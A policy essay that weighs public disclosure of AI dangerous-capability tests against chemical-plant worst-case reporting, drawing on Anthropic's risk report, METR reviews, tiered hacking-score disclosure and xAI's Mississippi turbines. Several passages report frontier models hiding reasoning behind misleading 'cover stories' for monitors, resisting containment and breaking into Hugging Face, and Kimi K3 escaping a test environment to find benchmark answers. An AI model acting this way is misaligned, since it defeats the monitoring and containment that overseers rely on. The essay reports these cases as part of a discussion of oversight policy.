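An incident database records a model's danger only after something has gone wrong. Developers can measure some of that danger earlier by giving the model a dangerous task under controlled conditions, such as breaking into a practice network, and recording how far it gets. These results are AI's closest equivalent to a chemical plant's worst-case scenario. In 1999 Congress faced the question of whether people are safer if everyone can read those scenarios, and the same question applies to these results.

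### Capability tests as worst-case scenarios

Capability tests and worst-case scenarios both describe harm that hasn't happened, and neither gives its probability. The estimated reach of a plant's worst-case chlorine release doesn't depend on how careful the operator is, just as a model's score on a hacking test doesn't depend on how many criminals will use the model.

Testers, like plants, must also choose which safeguards to count in a worst-case estimate. EPA let plants count dikes and walls, but nothing that needs power or an operator. An AI developer can leave hacking material out of training, which changes the model itself, or run a separate program, called a classifier, that screens for dangerous requests and answers. The classifier resembles a powered alarm, and there is good reason to switch it off for a worst-case test, because it can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026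 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post for security specialists on the blog ai.rud.is. Leaving material out of training is more like building a dike, but a weak one, because anyone who has the weights can train the model on what is missing.

The comparison breaks down because EPA's pessimistic assumptions tend to overstate the danger, while a capability test is more likely to understate it. Someone with better tools than the tester may get the model to do more. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibilities that models recognize tests more often, and are better at acting covertly, than the company believes. A low test score is therefore less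 reassuring than a short worst-case distance.

### What Anthropic published in August 2026

The 186-page report that disclosed the classifier gap covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its models in four categories. It raised its rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Because of the classifier gap, it also raised its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". It kept its rating for models automating AI research at "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is. The models had done so well on the company's best tests that they could no longer measure improvement.

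Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the whole report. It also described how it monitors its own use of the models, and included a review in which Claude, its AI, evaluated the assessment.

Some disclosures went beyond released products. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) led with Model 2, which Anthropic was using only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, another of its most advanced models. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on Model 2, because Anthropic had not released it. The company also disclosed some of its own mistakes. Those listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and another of training a model directly on misaligned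 behavior during a production run. These entries serve some of the same purpose as the five-year accident history in a chemical plant's risk management plan.

Other findings reached the public in a milder form. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The research group METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

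The public sentence was true as far as anyone knows, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3. A chemical plant with a worst-case distance of 13.8 miles would create the same problem if it reported "less than 14". EPA avoids this by requiring plants to report a specific number.

### What METR concluded with more access

METR's first review of the August report appeared on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

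The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

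The reason the risk is low matters more here than the rating, because it affects whether the risk will stay low. Safeguards that work now may also work on the next model. But if the risk is low only because current models can't do enough damage, it may rise with the next one, and Anthropic already had an unreleased model that was slightly more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a sound reason for leaving them out, since a list of what the monitors missed would help anyone trying to evade them, possibly including a future model that came across the list in its training data. The omission still made the company look safer than it was. METR partly corrected this impression by stating that the missing examples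 made the monitoring look weaker, without revealing how to evade it. SB 53 could require developers to disclose whether redacted material would make the risk look larger or smaller, which they currently don't have to do.

A METR review can also catch ordinary errors. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small survey of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

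Access has since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware and desks and be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to *Anthropic Gives Six at Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access*, a Japanese news article (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic also said it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish, though it can still redact confidential information.

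METR published two documents from this closer work on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic without payment, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

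The public can read that estimate but can't do much to check it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

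METR saw only a document for its October review, and nothing in the review was redacted. Its November assessment drew on far more internal data, but most of its best evidence was redacted. Companies may well grant deeper access only if they can limit what evaluators publish, in which case deeper access would make an evaluator's conclusions more reliable but harder for the public to check.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This sounds like a trade secret claim, though a much broader one than EPCRA allows. There is also a safety argument, because a method that speeds up one company's research could bring dangerous models sooner everywhere. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material each reason would justify withholding.

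### Models held back from release

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), draws on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release these models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, tests that depend on reading a model's reasoning will miss some of what it can do.

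Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This might protect the public from misuse, but the public would also learn less. Companies would describe the models with the most dangerous capabilities in confidential summaries to the state, but could choose whether to publish anything about them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's unreleased models, for example, had already broken into Hugging Face.

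OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Neither statement included a test result. The sources were anonymous and some wanted training to stop, so their account may be one-sided, but nobody outside the companies has the evidence to correct it.

### The case for openness

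In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems" and could not all be relied on to share it voluntarily. The signatories asked the companies to let staff criticize them openly and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization, so that staff could report a hazard even if their company concealed it. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and did not ask anyone to publish every test.

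That October, one of the signers, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a more specific proposal in *Time* with the policy analyst Dean Ball. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. They agreed that a developer should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, even if the model is still in development. Such a rule would cover Model 2 and its successors. Kokotajlo and Ball also wanted developers to publish their reasons for believing a model was safe, so that outside experts could look for flaws.

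The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave a broader reason: "Greater transparency, given current information deficits, can advance accountability, competition, and public trust." It used the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette companies knew a good deal about the harm their product did but kept it to themselves, so the public and lawmakers were slower to act.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as well as their conclusions. Developers' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Engineers at one company learn how another monitors its models mainly from public documents, because talking privately to a competitor is awkward and legally risky. Scientists outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much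 less than employees do from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Published evidence also lets other people judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

Cotra concedes that evaluators must work around confidential material and limited time. METR described its methods in its report on the Hugging Face breach but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra's argument is mostly about loss of control, where the useful evidence concerns how models behave and what monitors catch. It applies less well to biological weapons, where part of the evidence may be a correct answer to a dangerous question.

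None of these arguments is backed by a measurement of harm prevented. Their strength is that a developer has an interest in how its own results look, and METR's reviews showed this interest influencing a company that discloses more than most.

### The case for restriction

The opposing argument takes its terms from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper defines an information hazard as a risk created by spreading true information, and it divides these hazards into several types. A "data hazard" is specific information that someone could use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An "idea hazard" is a general idea that could start someone on a dangerous project even without such detail. An "attention hazard" arises when pointing to facts that are already available makes someone more likely to use them.

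The questions and answers in a biological weapons test can be a data hazard. A published score contains no instructions, so it is at most an attention hazard and should be handled differently.

Biologists have tried to publish dangerous findings while withholding the methods. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. This tiered disclosure required a system for giving the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but officials could not set up a workable one in time. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full, and a majority supported publishing Fouchier's.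 Both appeared within months.

An added worry with AI is that published scores can help attackers choose which model to target. If a company announces that one of its products is unusually good at finding software flaws, criminals know which product is worth trying to trick into helping them. If the model is unreleased, thieves and foreign intelligence agencies know which company's weights are worth stealing.

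This worry is reasonable, but companies already publicize their models' abilities in other ways. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. An intelligence agency that had read about those results would learn little more about which company to steal from by reading a line in a risk report. It is inconsistent for a company to publicize its model's mathematical results but withhold its hacking score for fear of attracting thieves.

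A specific finding, however, such as "This model can correct the mistake that most novices make at step four", would help someone planning an attack even without the correction itself. Developers can usually warn people without publishing such details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public reply to a critic that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for biological weapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His statement gives legislators enough information to act on without including any biological details.

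### Applying the chemical precedent

In the chemical case, the Justice Department mainly feared that an attacker would use the scenarios to compare thousands of plants. There are far fewer leading AI models, and an attacker can try several in an afternoon, so a public ranking saves the attacker much less work. Defenders can use the ranking too. If a company learns that cheap models can now exploit most known flaws, it has a reason to install security updates within days instead of weeks, and a firm that makes DNA to order can screen its customers more carefully. On this point, the precedent favors publishing the headline result of an AI test.

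Weighing the benefit to attackers against the benefit to defenders favors keeping a model's individual answers secret. An attacker can use a working method of breaking into a program as is, while the only defenders who need it are the people who maintain the program and perhaps a few security firms. A chemical plant's worst-case scenario was less useful to attackers because it described what a release would do but gave few instructions for causing one.

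Disclosure is more useful if someone can still reduce the hazard. A chemical plant could store its chlorine in smaller containers. An AI developer can retrain a model, add safeguards, limit who may use it, or decide not to release it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do very little. The UK's AI Security Institute called the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder. A result published the day after the weights can help people prepare, but it comes too late for them to press the developer. Kokotajlo and Ball's earlier deadline therefore suits AI better than a report due on release.

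Under the 1999 restrictions, plants did not have to do anything in exchange for secrecy. A state that lets a developer keep a capability result secret could ask for something in return, such as proof that the developer has reduced the capability or secured the weights.

AI disclosure compares worst with chemical disclosure on outside checking. People can look up a chemical scenario in a reading room or recalculate it from EPA's tables, but they can't recalculate a model's score from public facts. Someone has to run the model, with its safeguards off to show the worst case, and only the developer can allow that for a closed model. METR has more freedom in one respect than a researcher who reads the chemical scenarios, because it may publish conclusions about a named company. But it works at Anthropic by invitation, and another evaluator would also need an invitation to check its conclusions.

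### One hacking score in three tiers

The Chinese company Moonshot provided an unusually good case for tiered disclosure when it introduced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to let anyone download the weights. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

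Without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 points over the previous model. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the figures behind this calculation, because readers need both the 81 percent and the 9.5-point reduction to see how dangerous the model still was and how little the cuts achieved.

Moonshot did not divide its results among audiences as the table below does, but a regulator could require it.

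| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The three scores, a plain description of the test, the most serious thing the model managed to do, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Vetted evaluators | The number of tasks, the tools, time and attempts allowed, how the company graded success, samples of the model's work, and access to both versions |
| The people who run the test, and the makers of the affected software | The flaws themselves, the working attacks and the complete records |

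A headline percentage leaves out most of what a score means. Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent on Moonshot's test and 32 percent on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Moonshot's test counted tasks solved, while ExploitBench gave credit for partial progress through the stages of an attack, so the similar percentages don't mean that the tests agreed about K3. According to TechInformed, K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 of them on average. The public tier should therefore include the most serious thing the model managed to do.

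The headline also omits the margin of error. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent on the test, 4.7 points more than K3.1 Pro. A gap of that size could easily be chance if the test had 100 tasks, but almost certainly not if it had 2,000. Whether the gap is real would hardly matter to an attacker choosing between the two models, but it might matter to a regulator deciding which developer to question first.

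Publishing the scores does advertise to criminals that K3.1 Pro is a capable hacking tool and that DeepSeek's model may be slightly better. Anyone can already try both, so this probably saves a criminal an hour or two. The case for moving a score to the second tier is strongest for the untrimmed version, which scored 90.5 percent and is more worth stealing. Moving it would be a serious loss, though, because the public could not judge the cuts without it.

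Vetted evaluators could find out whether the test was fair, but they would depend on what the developer gave them. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures in its launch announcement before the weights came out. The company had promised the weights by November 4, less than two weeks after the announcement. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the earlier model, K3, after its July release. They found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, a finding that a developer might not have volunteered.

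In that test, the institutes ran only some of their evaluations because of how they had to host K3. Their overall estimate relied on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which is right for measuring a worst case but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

The second tier also requires everyone else to trust the evaluators. Two Western governments tested a Chinese company's model in the same month that the White House accused that company of using banned Nvidia chips. Their findings may be accurate, but a Chinese regulator would have reason to want its own evaluators to take part. Anthropic's arrangement with METR raises the opposite suspicion, that an evaluator who depends on a company for access may go easy on it, although METR's published criticism is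 some evidence against this. Using several evaluators with different sponsors would help with both problems, but more people would know the details.

Keeping the test content from almost everyone protects the measurement as well as the public. A model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the skill. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. But secrecy also hides bad tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks are too easy, whether several depend on the same flaw, or whether the grading program accepts attacks that don't work. Scores from two companies' secret tests also aren't comparable.

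A regulator could reduce these losses by having a second evaluator inspect a random sample of tasks. For software flaws, the developer could also publish each task after the software's maker had fixed the flaw and users had had time to update, which would gradually make the third tier's content public. This would not work for biological weapons tests, because there is no equivalent of a software update that makes people immune to a pathogen.

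## AI hazards without a local community

EPCRA gives people access to information about hazards near their homes. People who live near data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, may breathe exhaust from the generators that power the computers. But living nearby does not make them more likely than anyone else to suffer a cyberattack by a model running there.

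### The gas turbines at xAI's data centers

In June 2024 the Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. Local officials had negotiated privately with the company for months and told the public little about how it would power the site, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center. The center later sued xAI on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, so the timeline is one side's account.

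Residents soon noticed rows of gas turbines. In August the center asked the county health department for any permits for the site, and it found none. That answer was useful, but it didn't show how many turbines there were or what they emitted.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) photographed the site from the air in April and counted 35. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running, so SELC took thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation. The next day hundreds of people attended a hearing on the permit, and everyone who commented opposed it. In June SELC gave notice that the NAACP would sue. According to SELC, xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit, and the county approved the other 15.

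Meanwhile, xAI was planning a power plant for a second data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company that it needed no permit because the turbines sat on trailers and so counted as "mobile". The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) cites emails in which xAI's consultant then regularly updated the regulator, reporting three turbines on site in August, 18 by late November and plans for 27 by mid-December.

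Residents received no such updates. The first public sign that the turbines were running was their noise, in November. Krystal Polk, who owned a house across the street, learned that xAI was coming when black fences went up, according to *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight.

The permit exemption had therefore removed both a limit on pollution and the main source of public information. An application for a new plant must estimate its emissions, and Mississippi must let the public see and comment on applications for major sources. When xAI finally applied for a permit for 41 turbines in January 2026, residents could read that the plant might emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of health-harming pollutants a year.

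Some residents tried to protect themselves. Polk, who has asthma, emptied a house that had been in the family for generations and gave up plans to retire there. The NAACP describes a nurse living less than a mile from the turbines who wore earplugs at night, and a couple five and a half miles away who spent less time outdoors and discussed moving. Others tried to stop the plant. Shannon Samsa, a physician's assistant, helped collect more than 1,000 signatures. Hundreds of people went to the only public hearing, where nobody spoke in favor of the project, but the state approved the permit three weeks later.

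The NAACP sued in April 2026. Other plaintiffs proposed a class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. In June the US Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's case. It argued that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security because xAI's systems support military operations, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

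The judge, Debra Brown, rejected the government's request on October 19 and xAI's on October 30 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the Constitution allows citizens to bring such suits. The court has not yet decided what xAI owes, if anything. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasts a year.

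Neighbors with a few photographs and a right to sue had some effect on xAI, one of the world's largest AI companies. The Memphis City Council also set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to the company's sites. But residents had to collect much of the evidence themselves, and they did not prevent the plant from opening.

### What data centers must report

EPCRA's inventory rules apply to data centers because of the hazardous chemicals they store, not their computers. Any workplace that must keep safety data sheets has to report its hazardous chemicals above certain amounts. EPA's *EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting* lists thresholds of 500 pounds or less for extremely hazardous substances and 10,000 pounds for most others. Sulfuric acid counts as extremely hazardous, and a site with many lead-acid backup batteries can easily have 500 pounds of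 it. Diesel for backup generators reaches 10,000 pounds at roughly 1,400 gallons. In 2010 the data center company ViaWest told EPA that it might have broken reporting rules for sulfuric acid, lead and diesel at twelve sites.

These reports help a fire crew that has to enter a burning battery room. The people of Southaven could not have learned anything about the turbines' exhaust from these inventories, because they list the materials stored at a site and do not cover emissions.

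The Toxics Release Inventory covers emissions, but it leaves out power plants that burn only gas, according to EPA's *Electric Utilities*. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit 19 tons (38,000 pounds) of formaldehyde a year, more than the 25,000 pounds at which a manufacturer that produces a listed chemical must report it. The data center probably does not have to report either, since the covered industries are mostly manufacturing and mining.

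Governments have begun to require separate reports on electricity and water. Under rules the EU adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use to a European database every year. The rules keep each site's figures confidential and the public sees only totals, so a resident can learn roughly how much water a country's data centers use but not how much a nearby one uses.

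In the United States, developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before they will discuss a project. Officials may also treat a company's water or power use as a trade secret. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to avoid giving *The Oregonian* the figures for Google's water use. It settled the following year and released the figures, which showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. A company may have a real commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals can estimate fairly well how much computing a site does from its electricity use, but this is a weak reason to withhold information from residents who share its water supply.

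Developers disclose little about individual models either. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, only one of the 20 had direct figures for its energy use or emissions. Models with too little information for even an outside estimate accounted for 84 percent of the use. Better figures for each model would help customers choose an efficient one, but people living near a data center would still need figures for that site.

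### From disclosure to action

A data center's neighbors can use such figures much as a chemical plant's neighbors do, but people can't use information about a model's capabilities in the same way. The table compares two disclosures at each step through which information is supposed to reduce harm.

| Step | Ethylene oxide from the Port Neches plant | OpenAI's "critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra for hacking |
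|---|---|---|
| What the company discloses | Pounds released in a year | The highest risk level on the company's own scale |
| Who is exposed | People who live or work nearby | Anyone who relies on a computer that someone could attack |
| What they can learn about their own risk | A rough estimate, from air samples and distance | Almost nothing |
| What they can do | Complain, campaign, vote in local elections, sue over some violations or move | Install updates and keep backups, but mostly rely on the companies that hold their data |
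| Why the company might respond | Local opposition, bad press, pressure from regulators | Bad press and pressure from regulators, though the same skill may attract customers |
| What the company can change | Repair leaks and treat the exhaust | Retrain the model, add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it |

The company can act in both cases. The cases differ in the middle of the table, where the exposed people are supposed to give the company a reason to act.

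Even when two hazards do equal harm in total, people have much less reason to act on the one that is spread more widely. Suppose that 3,500 people live near a plant and each has a one-in-500 lifetime risk of cancer from it, the level EPA estimated at Port Neches. The plant would be expected to cause seven cancers among them. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an AI model adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 Americans. Over 70 years, the expected toll is seven deaths. But that risk is spread over about 340 million people, so each person's risk is about one in 49 million, nearly 100,000 times smaller than the risk to someone living near the plant.

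A neighbor with a one-in-500 risk might well spend an evening at a hearing, but hardly anyone would for a risk of one in 49 million. The public would also have little experience to learn from, because the chance of such an attack in those 70 years is less than 1 percent.

Lawsuits face a similar difficulty, because a plaintiff in federal court generally has to show a concrete injury to itself or, if it is an organization, to its members. The NAACP could do this by describing members who lived between less than one mile and five and a half miles from the turbines. Someone who wanted a court to stop the release of a dangerous model could not show that they were more likely than anyone else to be harmed, because a model's victims can usually be identified only after the harm, as Hugging Face was.

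People can also do less about these hazards through local politics. Memphis residents could press their city council for a share of xAI's taxes, but California has barred its cities from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Chemical harm without neighbors

Some chemical hazards also spread too widely for neighbors to help much. The Southaven turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form smog. According to the NAACP, this pollution crosses into Tennessee and adds to high ozone levels in a metropolitan area of more than a million people. No doctor could say which asthma attacks the turbines caused. SELC cites a study of NASA data that found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, but that evidence covers a region rather than any particular patient. The plant's greenhouse gases affect people everywhere,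 so they have no distinctly local victims.

Congress dealt with smog through permits and required controls rather than relying on neighbors to read reports. A new plant of this kind that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year must get a permit, use the best available pollution controls, and show that it won't push the air over federal limits. Disclosure supports these rules by helping regulators and citizens find violations. A court can order a plant to install the controls without proof of whose asthma it made worse, though a citizen group that sues still needs members who breathe the pollution.

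Smog is easier to deal with than a dangerous AI capability. Regulators can measure smog, and researchers can count the illnesses it causes at a fairly steady rate, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen once or never.

### Who could act in the neighbors' place

Customers are the obvious substitute for a local community, because they can take their money to another developer if they dislike what they read. But a dangerous capability is often useful to the person paying for it. A security firm may want the model that is best at finding software flaws, while criminals may use the same model to attack people who may never have bought anything from the developer. Clear cases of customers leaving a developer because of a dangerous capability are hard to find.

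Investors, who reacted to the first toxic release data, might react similarly to an AI disclosure that made lawsuits or new regulation seem likely. But a model that tests as dangerously good at hacking is also good at programming, so the result could make its developer more valuable. Insurers have a clearer interest in preventing harm because they pay for some of it. They could charge a developer more or require outside tests. But to set a fair price, they need to know how often incidents happen and how much they cost, and public incident databases can't provide reliable rates.

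Employees usually know about a hazard before anyone publishes it. They can object inside the company, resign or warn outsiders, and skilled researchers are hard for developers to replace. The employees who told Axios in November 2026 that their companies' unreleased models were unsafe gave the public information that no required report had provided. Employees are more useful as a source of disclosures than as an audience for them. They also depend on the company for their pay and may own shares in it.

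Journalists and watchdog groups are the closest counterparts in AI to the organizations that made the toxic release data useful. Their power comes mostly from persuading others to act. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, and the Midas Project's complaint forced OpenAI to defend its safety documents in public.

They also need accurate information. Luccioni and colleagues reviewed 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated an estimate of three watt-hours per request, or ten times as much as a Google search. The estimate combined a 2009 figure for searches with an offhand remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no inside knowledge of ChatGPT. The press spread this unreliable estimate in the absence of good figures from OpenAI.

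Rival developers have the expertise to understand a technical disclosure. A developer that reads how a competitor's model escaped from a test can check its own tests for the same weakness. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' break-ins soon after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first disclosure prompted the others. Rivals may also compete to match the capability that a disclosure reveals.

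Companies in other industries sometimes police their competitors. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the juice company POM Wonderful, which sued Coca-Cola over misleading claims about pomegranate juice under a federal law that lets companies sue competitors for deceptive marketing. An AI developer might be able to do the same if a rival's false safety claims took away its customers. It would have less reason to sue if the whole industry made similar claims.

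The operators of likely targets are the closest equivalent to a chemical plant's neighbors. Banks, hospitals, power companies and software makers know that attackers are interested in them, and they can prepare. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, warnings let a software maker repair its flaws and users replace their access tokens. A hospital that learns which flaws models can exploit can fix those first, if it has the staff. For biological weapons, the equivalent recipients are public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order. These organizations can reduce the damage, but they can't make the developer change the model. A small hospital has much less influence on OpenAI than a city council has on a chemical plant.

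Governments can make a developer act. The EU's AI Office demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic after their disclosures, and California's attorney general investigated OpenAI and then sued it. Governments can also represent people who don't know they are at risk, and can do so better than any other substitute. But they have other interests. In Southaven, the state regulator exempted the turbines, and the Justice Department tried to stop the neighbors' lawsuit because it considered xAI's computing important to the military. A confidential report only to officials is of little use if they want the project to continue.

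### Three gaps between disclosure and results

Shen and colleagues argue that AI disclosure laws can fail even when they have a suitable audience. Their January 2026 paper is about laws on training data disclosure, particularly California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used. They identify three fallacies, each of which makes a law fall short of its purpose.

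The specification gap appears when the required information doesn't answer the question that justified the law. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its data include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned from their medical history would need to search the data for it, and no current law gives them that right. Dangerous-capability reports can fail in the same way. A hospital can learn from a "critical" rating that a model is good at hacking, but not whether it can break into the kind of software the hospital uses.

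The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues use food labels as a warning, because many people have proposed "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and fines under California's unfair competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books could face a much more expensive lawsuit, so it may be cheaper to disclose too little and risk the fine.

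Checking a claim about an AI model's capabilities is even harder, because a laboratory that can buy a carton of juice to test cannot buy a closed model with its safeguards removed.

Even a relevant and true disclosure can fail to have its intended effect. Readers may not understand it, they may have no better product to choose, or the company may respond unhelpfully. After the United States required labels to identify sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from reporting too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by warning that every model might be dangerous, which would be accurate in a narrow legal sense but wouldn't help readers tell one model from another.

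Shen and colleagues recommend that each law have one clear purpose, a standard format and an agency with enough money to enforce it. They also want laws to support intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret the data for everyone else. This fits the evidence from chemical reporting, where health risks fell most in states that analyzed the release data and publicized the results. Interpretation would help less with the impact gap for dangerous capabilities, because readers who understand the danger may still have no way to reduce it.

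In a related argument in the *George Washington Law Review* in 2024, Neel Guha and co-authors examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI, and described a "regulatory alignment problem", in which a rule doesn't serve its intended purpose. As Shen and colleagues summarize their view, disclosure can be feasible and cheap to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on. Its low cost may even be part of the problem, since a law that is easy to pass can replace a stricter one, as critics of the Toxics Release Inventory feared.

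### The national public as an audience

These criticisms apply mainly to disclosure that works through individual choices. Voters and legislators can respond to a hazard without knowing which of them it will harm. Congress passed EPCRA for the whole country, for example, after accidents in Bhopal and Institute, West Virginia, even though most Americans lived nowhere near either place.

California responded similarly to the AI incidents of 2026. About four months after OpenAI and Hugging Face published their first accounts of the breach, the state recommended much stricter rules. The disclosures were one cause, but the governor was also responding to reports of attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Still, legislators could hardly have asked about the breach if both companies had kept it secret.

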